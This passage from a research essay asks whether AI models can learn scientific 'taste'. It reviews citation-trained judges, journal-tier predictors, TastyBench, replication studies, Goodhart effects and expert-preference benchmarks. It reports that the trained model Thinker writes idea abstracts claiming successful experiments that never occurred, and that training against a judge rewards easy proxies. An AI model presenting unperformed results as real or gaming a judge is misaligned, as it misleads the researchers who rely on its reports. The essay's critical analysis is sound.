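But the rewards are relative and always average one half, so four useless ideas get the same average reward as four brilliant ones, and the judge can't reject all four. Every idea also starts from a paper that is already popular, so Thinker never has to choose between that paper's topic and a neglected one, like the monitoring study's.

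In the earlier version, a 30-billion-parameter Thinker beat the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons on new papers from the training period, and in 83.0% on papers from later in 2025. Tong and colleagues also ran the tournament with an ordinary model as judge, one that hadn't been trained on citations, and the resulting Thinker won 73.0% and 70.5% of its comparisons. Since an untrained Thinker would win 50%, well over half of the improvement came without any citation training.

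Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, picked all the winners by voting on which of two ideas would get more citations. On real papers, the panel's vote matched the citation record 84.4% of the time, which is a reason to take its forecasts seriously. It is less clear that the panel can forecast citations for ideas. Thinker won an average of 54.2% of comparisons against the three panel members, and each member voted on its own ideas in those comparisons.

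Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. This is a bigger problem because Thinker writes each idea as the abstract of a finished paper, reporting successful experiments that never took place. One abstract claims that a new training method recovers correct answers that were previously out of reach. Gemini 3 Pro preferred it partly because it was "better-branded". If a laboratory ran the experiment, the method might not work at all.

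### Learning from journal decisions

Citations might be a poor measure even of scientific opinion. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) point out that citations take years to accumulate, depend partly on the journal and the authors' connections, and aren't available to a referee deciding whether an idea deserves attention. They train models on where papers were published instead. Their first version, *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (March 2026), concentrated on management research, and the revised paper covers eight social sciences.

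The researchers sorted each field's journals into four tiers, from exceptional to limited. They turned every article into a short pitch that contained the research question and theory but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Then they fine-tuned existing language models, training them further to predict the tier from the pitch. In management, they used 4,479 pitches for training and tested the models on 120 new ones, 30 from each tier, so guessing would score 25%.

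The best model, with only four billion parameters, scored 59.2%. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6% by majority vote, excluding 31 pitches with tied votes. Eleven leading general models averaged 31.1%. In the other fields, scores for the best fine-tuned model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

Much of the gap between the models comes from the format of the test. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven general models never used the lowest one. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches at a time and asked which was better, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 84.3% of 300 pairs. The same model without fine-tuning was correct in 76.0%, and GPT-5.2 in 78.7%. So the general models could identify the pitch from the better journal fairly well, but mostly failed to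 draw the lines between tiers where the field does.

The editors had a similar problem. They hardly agreed on exact tiers, scoring 0.047 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored 0.307 on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. A model trained on thousands of examples of these tiers had a large advantage over an editor who saw eight pitches and had to guess the boundaries between them.

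Gong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with written reasoning, roughly the approach behind Scientific Judge, but it reached only 40.3%. They suggest that this kind of judgement is tacit, so models learn it better from examples than by writing out reasons. They may be right, but Tong and colleagues got large gains with written reasoning, using pairs instead of tiers and over 100 times as many training examples. The low score may therefore be due more to Gong and colleagues' set-up than to the judgement being tacit.

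The label has its own weaknesses. It is based on the journal, so a weak paper in a top journal counts as exceptional. The training data also contain only published papers, and a paper in a modest journal may have been rejected elsewhere or never submitted to a better one. In seven of the eight fields, Gong and colleagues checked their tiers against citation metrics, so citations still influence the labels.

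A model could also do well by learning which topics and phrases go with which journals. The team argues that if such surface clues were enough, untrained models would have done better. This isn't very convincing, since an untrained model has had no chance to learn which clues go with which tier. The team also ran a more helpful test, in which they cut each pitch down to a brief statement of the idea. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, but the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model had apparently learned something about the ideas, while the smaller one relied heavily on how the pitches were written.

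Standards also change. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the 2025 pitches, while the same type of model trained on recent papers scored 58.3%. The older-trained model also predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant paradigms, and they propose using the models only for triage. Across the eight fields, the models' most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average, so people could concentrate on the uncertain cases.

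### A harder test of citation forecasting

TastyBench, an early benchmark posted on the forum LessWrong, gives a much less flattering picture of language models. Its creators started with 200 papers from January to March 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed better algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning. For each paper they fitted a straight line to its citations over the first 15 months:

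C(t) = a + bt

The slope *b* is the citation velocity, the number of citations the paper gains each month. A language model then reduced each abstract to its core idea, and another model compared the ideas in pairs. The researchers combined the results into a ranking using Elo, the chess rating system, and measured how well this ranking correlated with the ranking by citation velocity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and several weaker models barely predicted citation velocity. Changing the instructions made no difference. For 25 papers, the researchers replaced the core idea with a 300- to 400-word summary of the method, which didn't help much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro did score 0.525 when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss results. The researchers consider citation velocity a flawed measure, and they had no human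 scores for comparison.

### Why the results differ

The tests themselves must account for much of the difference between scores on TastyBench and on Tong and colleagues' earlier test. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are only slightly newer than the models in TastyBench, scored 72.7% and 75.7% on the earlier test without special training in predicting citations, so such training can't be the main explanation.

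| | Scientific Judge | Journal-tier models | TastyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Citations on one date | Tier of the journal | Citations per month over 15 months |
| Text shown | Title, abstract and date | Research question and theory | Core idea of the abstract |
| Test material | 1,000 pairs, at least a twofold gap | 120 management pitches | 38 papers on one topic |
| Score for guessing | 25% | 25% | Correlation of 0 |
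| Main result | 82.7% | 59.2% | Little predictive skill |

Pair selection alone can have a huge effect. Suppose a judge gives each paper a score, and its scores have a correlation of ρ with the logarithm of the papers' citation counts. If both follow a bell curve, the judge's accuracy on two papers that are *d* standard deviations apart is

accuracy = Φ( ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a judge with ρ = 0.5, and let one standard deviation be a threefold difference in citations. When one paper has 1.25 times as many citations as the other, say 40 and 32, the judge is right 53% of the time. That rises to 66% when the gap is threefold, 79% when it is ninefold and 89% when it is 27-fold. One judge, with the same skill throughout, could look almost useless or very impressive.

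Tong and colleagues' test only includes pairs with at least a twofold gap. TastyBench ranks all its papers, including neighbours with nearly the same velocity, and excludes those with fewer than 20 citations, which removes the most obviously unpopular papers. Its papers also all cover one narrow subject, so a model can't raise its score by favouring more fashionable subjects, such as language models over formal logic.

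The sample is also small. Thirty-eight papers make 703 possible pairs but provide only 38 independent outcomes, and with so few, a measured correlation can easily be off by 0.3 in either direction. So a judge with a true correlation of 0.3, which would choose correctly in about 60% of all pairs, could appear to have no skill. Testing several models doesn't solve this, because any quirks in the 38 papers affect all the results.

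The text shown to the models may also matter. A real title and abstract may name a famous model, claim to beat the previous record and hint at how well the authors write. TastyBench removes most of this. Its models did better with the full introduction and methods but not with a summary of the method, which suggests that much of the useful information is in the framing and results, though with so few papers this is only a guess. A simple test would be to show Scientific Judge the TastyBench ideas and then the original abstracts of the same papers.

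The AI system with 1,000 GPU hours to use faces a task closer to TastyBench's, so 82.7% accuracy on finished papers with very different citation counts is a poor guide to how well it would choose.

### What the word "taste" adds

Given descriptions of finished papers, a trained model can often predict which of two will get far more citations in the next year or so, or estimate how prestigious a journal one appeared in. At least the citation predictions also work on papers the model has never seen. Calling this skill taste suggests that a researcher who followed the model's preferences would choose better research. None of these experiments tested that, because nobody used the models to choose projects and then did the work.

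All of these labels also reflect a community's judgment. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) instead targets the taste of individual scientists, which at least allows for good researchers to disagree.

Other benchmarks use the word "taste" just as loosely. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) covers six disciplines and compares models' judgements with an "Academic Taste Index", which combines seven measures from publication databases. Most of the ten models did better when they could use tools to look up statistics about publications and citations. That may be a sensible way to assess an existing paper, but it can't help with a project that nobody has started.

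## Where imitating a field's consensus fails

An AI system that chose its projects using a judge trained on citations would mostly do the kind of work its field already rewards. That would often be sensible, because researchers know their subjects well. But some heavily cited results are wrong, novel work tends to be cited late, and a few important papers are hardly cited for decades. Using the judge to steer research creates more problems, because people and models adapt to whatever it rewards.

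### Popular results that don't hold up

A surprising result attracts readers partly because it contradicts what they believed, and for the same reason it is more likely to be false. Referees could compensate by asking for stronger evidence. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) suggest that referees may instead accept weaker evidence when a result is surprising.

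"Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones" examined 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate, meaning they repeated the experiments to see whether the results appeared again. Of these papers, 41 were from psychology journals, 18 from economics journals and 21 from *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year.

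Before the replications, experts bet on the results in prediction markets, where the price of a bet shows how likely the traders think an outcome is. The prices were a good guide to which results would replicate, and the papers the traders doubted tended to have more citations. Specialists apparently had a fair idea of which results were unreliable, but citation counts didn't reflect it.

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest, as a possible explanation, that journals accept weaker evidence for more interesting results. Popular published papers would then tend to be less reliable, even if popularity and reliability were unrelated among submissions. Suppose each manuscript gets one to three points for interest and one to three for reliability, all nine combinations are equally common, and a journal accepts anything with at least four points in total. The accepted papers with one point for interest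 all have three for reliability, while those with three for interest average two for reliability. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy couldn't test this explanation because they had no data on rejected manuscripts.

Later work has weakened the finding. Even in Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's own data, the gap is small and not statistically significant within psychology alone. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) used 190 replication attempts, 80 of which succeeded. The more cited papers replicated slightly more often, if anything, but the data were about 13 times as likely if citations and replication were unrelated as if they were related. The two studies share some papers, so they aren't fully independent.

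Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, also found no relationship between a paper's citations and its replicability, but papers that received more media attention were more likely to fail to replicate. This matters because Tong and colleagues counted the citation-trained judge's success at predicting online attention as a sign that its skill generalises.

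The relationship is reversed in at least one field, *systems biology*, which uses computer models of cells and organisms. Other researchers can check whether a published model gives the reported results. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* reports that, among papers from 2013 to 2020, those with reproducible models had about 3.4 more citations on average, or roughly 30% more. Researchers can build on a model that runs, so it makes sense that they would cite it more.

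It is therefore doubtful that popular work is generally less reliable. There is better evidence that, in psychology, citations are little help in judging reliability either way. Even that is a problem for anyone who wants to build on published results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports that 151 of 274 positive claims replicated, or 55%. If citations don't help distinguish those claims from the 123 that didn't replicate, even a perfect forecast of citations won't help.

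Failed replications seem to do little to reduce a paper's citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap after the failed replications came out, and only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure. von Hippel (2022) also concluded that failed replications hadn't done much to reduce the influence of the original findings. With a larger sample of 228 papers, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found an average decline of 14%. A paper that would have collected 50 citations a year would then collect 43, so it would still count as very successful in the data used to train a model on citations.

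### Novel work takes longer

A paper that extends a familiar method already has an audience, but one that joins two distant subjects may not. Few people know both literatures, and those who do need time to work out whether the combination is useful. We should therefore expect the most novel papers to gain readers slowly at first, even when they turn out well.

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, tested this on all the research articles from 2001 in Web of Science, a large citation database. They treated a paper as novel if its reference list included a pair of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. The less the two journals had in common, the more the pair counted:

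novelty = Σ (1 − similarity of the two journals), summed over all the new pairs

Only about one paper in nine had any new pairs. The most novel papers were more likely than others to be in the top 1% by citations in the long run, but less likely in the first few years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than expected, and many of their later citations came from distant fields.

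An impact predictor trained on early citations would learn to give such papers lower scores, and one trained on journal prestige probably would too. The newest test of Scientific Judge used citations from the first seven to eleven months, when this bias should be close to its strongest.

The study is less helpful to someone deciding which novel idea to back. Citations to novel papers varied more, so more of these papers failed and more succeeded. The measure is also indirect. A reference list can combine two distant journals because the authors had a brilliant idea, because they work between two disciplines, or because they cited something irrelevant. A completely new idea that draws on familiar journals would score zero.

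### Papers that wait for decades

Some papers wait much longer. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*, looked for them among 22 million papers from more than a century of research. Earlier studies had used arbitrary cut-offs, such as at least ten years of neglect. Ke and colleagues instead draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then measure how far the real record falls below the line:

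B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from year 0 to the best year

Here c_t is the number of citations in year *t* and ℓ_t is the height of the line that year. A paper that gains citations steadily scores about zero. One that gets none in years 0 to 9 and then 30 in year 10 scores 3 + 6 + … + 27 = 135. A longer sleep or a higher peak raises the score.

Ke and colleagues found no clear boundary between sleeping beauties (papers recognized long after publication) and ordinary papers. Many of the extreme cases became important in a different discipline from the one in which they appeared. For example, the chemists William Hummers and Richard Offeman published a method for making graphite oxide in 1958. It attracted little attention until physicists isolated graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) in 2004 and graphite oxide became a convenient starting material for making graphene.

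No impact predictor trained in 1960 could have forecast this. An expert with excellent taste probably couldn't have either, so chemists in 1958 weren't necessarily wrong to work on other things. But the case shows that a paper can have few citations because its uses don't exist yet.

Sleeping beauties are also easy to overrate, because we only notice the neglected papers that later became highly cited. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, a 2020 simulation study that uses citation records from psychology, notes that nearly 40% of articles get five or fewer citations within three years. Very few articles become highly cited after the usual counting periods. An AI system that picked neglected papers at random to build on would therefore mostly pick ones that stay neglected. Some of them may deserve more attention, but we can't tell how many from citation records.

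### When the score becomes the target

These failures would exist even if nobody used an impact predictor, but using one to choose research adds another, usually called Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it to control the economy. Dougherty and Horne quote the popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

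Part of the problem comes from selecting the highest-scoring proposals. Suppose a judge scores research proposals and is exactly right about 99% of them, whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The other 1% are worth only one point, but the judge gives them 12, perhaps because their titles name a famous product. On random pairs, this judge would have a pairwise accuracy of about 98%, far better than any real judge. But the more proposals it chooses from, the more likely it is to pick one of those it overrates.

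| Proposals in the pile | Chance that the winner is an overrated one | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 6.6 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.3 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.3 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.1 |

With ten proposals the judge is very useful. With 100 it does worse than choosing at random, which would average about five, and with 500 it almost always picks a bad one. Its errors are just as rare as before, but choosing the top score selects for them.

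Training a model against the judge, as Tong and colleagues did with Scientific Thinker, is a stronger form of selection. Training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well before, so it doesn't have to come across an overrated proposal by luck. Some features associated with citations are also very easy to produce. Dougherty and Horne list earlier studies in which citation counts were related to the length of a paper's title and to whether the title contained a colon or a hyphen. A judge could learn such patterns from its training data, and a model can add a colon to a title without improving the research.

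Dougherty and Horne think that citations have already become targets, because universities use them in hiring and promotion, and that they have lost their value as a measure of good work. Their data show that citations are a poor guide to replication now, but not that they used to be a better one, as the authors more or less admit.

Aiming at a proxy isn't always harmful, though. If systems biologists made their models reproducible only to get more citations, the models would still be reproducible. The danger depends on whether the easiest way to raise the score also improves the research.

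### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can also change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose use changes the data they are later tested on. The paper calls a model *performatively stable* if it makes the best possible predictions about the data that results from using it. Developers who keep retraining on new data will often end up with such a model, and the data will then give them no reason to change it.

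In the simplest case, let *p* be the forecast share of next year's papers on a topic, *b* the share the topic would get if nobody saw a forecast, and ε how strongly researchers follow the forecast. The actual share is

y = b + εp

The forecast is stable when it equals the outcome, which happens at p = b / (1 − ε). Say the reasoning method would get 20% of a field's papers without any forecast (b = 0.2), and ε is 0.6. A forecast of 20% leads to 32% of papers. The developers retrain on that and predict 32%, which leads to about 39%, and this continues until forecast and outcome meet at 50%. The model now looks perfectly accurate, but the method's share of papers is two and a half times what it would have been without a forecast.

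If researchers instead avoid crowded topics, ε is negative, and at −0.6 the share settles at 12.5%. Either way, as with the citation oracle, the model's accuracy isn't evidence about how much work the topic deserved.

Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a scientific field, but the sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts ran something close to it with music. For *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they built a website where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. At one point they secretly reversed the download counts, so the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered. People also downloaded fewer songs overall after the reversal.

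Unlike a music chart, research has some protection against undeserved popularity, because experiments can fail. But neglected research is harder to check than a neglected song, because listeners could try the song in three minutes, while it may take a year to find out whether a research direction is any good.

### When a field changes its methods

Prediction also relies on what worked in the past continuing to work. Until 2012, for example, most leading systems for recognising objects in photographs used features designed by hand. That year a neural network called AlexNet entered the main international competition, and its top five guesses missed the right answer 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years almost everyone in the field used neural networks. A model trained on computer-vision papers from 2005 to 2011 would have learned that hand-designed features were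 more likely to work, which was true in every year of its training data.

Patterns about quality can also fail to hold from one period to another. In systems biology, when researchers counted papers from 2010 onwards, reproducible models had only a weak citation advantage, with about a 70% probability that it was real. When they counted from 2013 onwards, that probability was above 95%. Gong and colleagues' model, trained on older management papers, became outdated in a similar way.

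Retraining eventually fixes this, but the new examples have to exist first, so somebody has to do the unfashionable work while the predictor still rates it poorly. If every researcher followed the predictor, the evidence that it was out of date might never appear.

### 90,000 proposals and the papers of 2026

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an AI system should not respond to these failures by distrusting consensus and pursuing ideas that nobody else has. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that human researchers published.

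Agents running on six language models each had 20 steps to write one proposal. They could search only the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Some agents received only a description of the area. Others also got a topic, a map of which topics were crowded, or access to earlier agents' proposals. The comparison set was 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

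A language model summarised every paper and proposal under five headings, which were the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. A second model then compared each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and noted which headings matched. Since many papers share a problem and few share an approach, rarer matches count for more:

weight of a heading = −log₂(share of 2026 papers that match another 2026 paper on it)

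In machine learning systems, 28% of papers share a problem with another paper and only 4% share an approach, so the problem heading gets a weight of 1.8 and the approach heading gets 4.6. A paper's score is the weighted share of its headings that at least one proposal matched. Zhong and colleagues compare the average score with what the 2026 papers score when matched against one another.

The agents reached only 18% of this human level on ideas and about 26% on the literature they cited. They found the field's problems far more often than its approaches. Generating more proposals didn't help much, even when there were as many proposals as papers. The human level is a demanding standard because people publishing in August could have read papers from January and the agents couldn't, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

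Low agreement doesn't show that the proposals were bad, so Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without being told which was which. Half of the proposals had a matching paper, and half of the papers had a matching proposal. Each document got two reviews, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Overall rating | Feasibility | Expected success | Reviews that guessed "AI" |
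|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 papers with a matching proposal | 50.0 | 74.5 | 69.0 | 41% |
| 2026 papers with none | 49.0 | 76.3 | 72.4 | 38% |
| AI proposals with a matching paper | 39.2 | 66.2 | 54.2 | 86% |
| AI proposals with none | 37.9 | 61.5 | 46.6 | 86% |

Reviewers expected the proposals found in no human paper to be the least successful. Zhong and colleagues conclude that these proposals look like weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

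### Does the conclusion follow?

The reviewers weren't really blind, because they recognised the AI texts in 86% of reviews. Anyone who thinks poorly of AI research could have marked those texts down, which makes the gap between proposals and papers hard to interpret. The comparison between the two groups of proposals is less affected, because reviewers recognised exactly the same share of each.

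Nobody carried out any of the proposals, either. The 2026 papers describe finished work, and their abstracts often report that the method succeeded, so reviewers had good reason to give them a higher chance of success. Again, this affects the comparison with human papers more than the comparison between proposals. But without results, we have only the reviewers' expectations of how the proposals would turn out, and an idea may look less feasible to them just because it is unfamiliar.

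The difference between the two groups of proposals is also small. Reviewers estimated the chance of success by choosing one of five bands, and the averages for both groups are closest to the 30–50% band. The groups' overall ratings differ by just over one point in 100. If individual scores for expected success typically varied by about 30 points, a gap of 7.6 points between two sets of 96 reviews would be less than two standard errors, which is suggestive but could be luck.

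The results for individual models count more strongly against treating agreement with the field as a sign of quality. Llama 4 Scout, an older model from Meta, matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers gave it by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest, 46.9, and beat the 2026 papers on soundness, presentation and contribution. When agents received only a description of their area, DeepSeek's proposals scored between 0.8% and 1.7% on idea matching, while Llama's scored between 2.7% and 4.8%. Llama's proposals may have been so general that they overlapped with many papers. Six models are too few to show that matching goes with *low* quality, but they are enough to show that matching is a poor way to rank models by the quality of their ideas.

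Zhong and colleagues partly agree. They say they use "taste" descriptively, and that a high match doesn't by itself mean better research. A weak 2026 paper counts as much as a strong one in their comparison.

A proposal counted as unmatched if nobody had published something similar within eight months. Novel papers tend to gain recognition slowly, and sleeping beauties take much longer, so some good ideas would probably fail this test. But that is no reason to think that many of the unmatched proposals are good.

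AI proposals that no human shares are not unusually good on average, and they may be slightly less likely to work than proposals that people also thought of. This matters because people may be tempted to treat an agent's strangest ideas as its most creative ones.

### Where the literature is dense

Agents might also be better at executing familiar research, whatever the quality of their ideas. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) tested this with papers from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich, where AI agents write complete economics papers using public data. A tournament pairs these papers with one another and with papers from leading journals, and a language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, judges which paper in each pair is better.

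To measure how crowded a paper's subject was, Zampa compared its abstract numerically with about 1.67 million other economics abstracts. The score averages over the 100 most similar abstracts:

S = (1/100) × Σ exp((s_j − 1) / τ)

Here s_j is the similarity of abstract *j*, with 1 for a perfect match, and τ sets how quickly an abstract's weight falls as its similarity drops. At τ = 0.1, an abstract with a similarity of 0.9 contributes 0.37, and one with 0.7 contributes 0.05. A high score therefore means many very similar papers exist.

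Among 928 AI papers, a one-standard-deviation increase in this score was associated with 45 more Elo points in the tournament (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). That would raise the chance of beating an otherwise equal opponent from 50% to about 56%. For the 41 human papers, the estimate was 11 points. Human papers averaged 1,743 points and AI papers 1,263, so the effect is small compared with the difference between the groups.

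Zampa thinks the most likely explanation is that agents write better papers where there is more literature to learn from. If the judge favored familiar subjects, human papers on those subjects should benefit too, and Zampa found no clear sign that they did. But this argument depends on very few human papers, and their confidence interval, −34 to 56, includes the 45 points found for the AI papers. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant on a more conservative tournament score but not on Elo. Zampa calls the evidence suggestive and recommends repeating the test with human judges and a larger, more varied set of human papers.

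Even if Zampa is right, an agent's advantage in familiar territory is only one factor in the choice. For the laboratory that relies on the monitoring tool, the monitoring study was worth 23 points, assuming a 25% chance of finding the fault, and the reasoning method was worth 9. If an agent working with little prior literature had only a 15% chance, the study would still be worth about 15 points. The reasoning method becomes the better choice only when that chance falls below about 7%. A laboratory would need to know how much worse its agents do in areas with little prior literature, and a tournament judged by another model can't measure that.

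### When a departure is worth following

Most departures from consensus are mistakes, because there are many more bad ideas than good ones and researchers have already rejected many of the bad ones. An agent that proposes something nobody else is doing may have noticed something the field missed, but it may also have overlooked the paper that explains why the idea fails, or just produced an unusual combination of words. The proposal looks much the same in each case, so we have to look at how the agent arrived at it.

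A departure from consensus is more informative when it comes from something the rest of the field doesn't have. If the laboratory with the faulty monitoring tool has private records of 300 missed failures, all under the same conditions, its interest in the problem is based on evidence. It can learn very little from other groups' lack of interest, because they haven't seen the records. But if a hundred groups had seen similar records and moved on, the laboratory should want to know why before using its compute on the problem.

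The reason for the consensus also matters. Researchers' agreement is strong evidence when many of them have tested a method separately and rejected it, but much weaker evidence about whether the work would succeed when they avoid a topic because it is hard to publish or because they expect others to avoid it. In the prediction markets on replication, for example, experts who were asked which results would hold up gave better answers than anyone could have got from citation counts, although they came from the same fields that produced the citations.

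A cheap test can do much of the remaining work. Suppose 2% of an agent's unusual ideas are excellent, and a ten-hour experiment gives a promising result for 80% of the excellent ones and 10% of the others. An idea that passes then has a probability of being excellent of

(0.02 × 0.8) / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 14%

That is seven times better than before, though six out of seven ideas that pass will still disappoint. Whether to go on to the next stage depends on the resources it needs and how valuable an excellent idea would be. If an agent can't name any experiment that would count against its idea, and can't say what it knows that other researchers don't, the field's lack of interest is probably a better guide than the agent's own judgment.

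## Judging research by expert opinion and by results

If a laboratory doesn't want to use citations to choose what its AI system works on, it needs another standard. It could ask experts which of two projects they prefer, or look at what the people who know a project best plan to do next. It could also run the experiments and judge the choice by the results. Opinions take only hours to collect, while results take longer and exist only for projects that somebody carries out.

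### What safety researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The team started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. The model then wrote 135 new proposals to answer 45 of the questions. One question, close to the topic of the monitoring study, was how to anticipate attacks on a monitoring system when nobody has designed tests for those attacks.

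Ten safety researchers scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each group of three proposals. They scored the proposals alone, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how well each researcher's preferences agreed with those of the other pair. The two pairs hadn't talked to each other, so persuasion within a pair couldn't raise this agreement by itself.

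| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Chance alone would produce agreement half the time, so the researchers' first opinions had very little in common. Discussion alone didn't change that. Agreement rose only for judgements a researcher was strongly confident in, and with about 70 comparisons on each side, the nine-point rise is only slightly larger than its standard error. The evidence for filtering by confidence is better, because after discussion, strongly confident judgements matched other researchers' judgements far more often than the rest did.

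Keeping only pairs with a gap of at least two points raised agreement from 68% to 83%, but left 19 comparisons. To get more comparisons, the team also paired proposals written for different questions. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, each labelled with the preference of one strongly confident researcher. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of the labels. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

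The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels when it could reason for longer, up from 48%. Every other model scored close enough to 50% that luck could explain the result. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels. If the 60% and 69% figures describe the same runs, it matched the label on only about four of the other 18 pairs.

According to Baig and colleagues, this is because models comparing two proposals for the same question gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, although the models' instructions included a rubric that told the researchers not to. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points, so part of the low score came from misapplying the rubric. The laboratory's choice between the reasoning method and the monitoring study is more like a comparison of proposals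 for different questions, where the best model was already well above chance.

### What 77% agreement means

A little arithmetic helps in reading these numbers. Suppose each pair has a right answer, and each researcher independently finds it with probability *q*. Two researchers then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to a *q* of about 62%, so researchers who seem to agree almost at random may still have some skill. Agreement of 77% corresponds to a *q* of about 87%. A judge that always knew the right answer would therefore match about 87% of the labels, so a model could score above 77%.

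The assumption that there is a right answer matters a great deal. The ten researchers, recruited through two organisations, could also have agreed 77% of the time because they had read the same papers and had the same blind spots. Nobody carried out the proposals, so we don't know whether the ones they preferred would have turned out better.

### What the filters leave out

After discussion, only 65 of the 353 comparisons within a question came from strongly confident researchers, and 19 of those had a two-point gap. The benchmark therefore tests whether models recognise differences that looked large and clear to an expert. A laboratory choosing between two good projects would want to know how well a model judges close comparisons, and the filters remove most of those. Confidence can also mislead, because a researcher who knows a subject well may have more reasons to be unsure.

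About 37% of researchers' disagreements in the recorded discussions came from problems that more reading or clearer writing might have fixed, such as misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from the different weights people gave to importance, tractability and novelty.

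An experiment could resolve a disagreement about how likely a technique is to generalise, and so about the probabilities in a project's expected value, but not one about how much novelty should count relative to importance. Selecting confident judgements with large gaps makes the labels more consistent, but they still reflect the weights of the researchers who made them, which may not suit a laboratory with different aims.

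The laboratory could learn more from the same experts by asking them separately how likely a study is to succeed and how valuable success would be. Two researchers who score the monitoring study 2 and 4 might both give it a 25% chance of finding the fault and disagree only about the value of finding it. The laboratory could then combine their 25% estimate with its own judgment of that value.

### Better designs, disputed questions

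TASTE's labels combine the research question and the method in one score. Hall and Myers (2026) asked about them separately in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* Their test, SnyderBench, compares AI proposals about American politics with condensed versions of highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist who was Hall's adviser.

Hall and Myers gave summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers to 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic and had each model write 15 proposals. More than 260 were usable. AI graders and PhD candidates in American politics then compared each of these with a Snyder paper, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly and which proposal would teach us more about an important question, assuming nobody knew the answers yet.

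GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often proposed simply comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in other ways. From January 2026, almost all the new models beat Snyder's published designs. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which something close to chance, such as a very narrow election result, decides who is affected by a policy or event. But graders mostly still judged Snyder's questions more valuable.

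The result on design is impressive, but it is weaker evidence about Snyder than it seems. Some of his papers are decades old, and political scientists now expect stronger evidence about causes. A current PhD student might also beat some of those designs. The published papers also describe completed studies, while a proposal can rely on data that turn out not to exist.

Hall and Myers also found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. This is compatible with the graders' overall preference for Snyder's questions. If each grader independently picks Snyder's question 65% of the time, regardless of the pair, two graders will agree on only about 55% of pairs.

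### Can anyone learn which questions are valuable?

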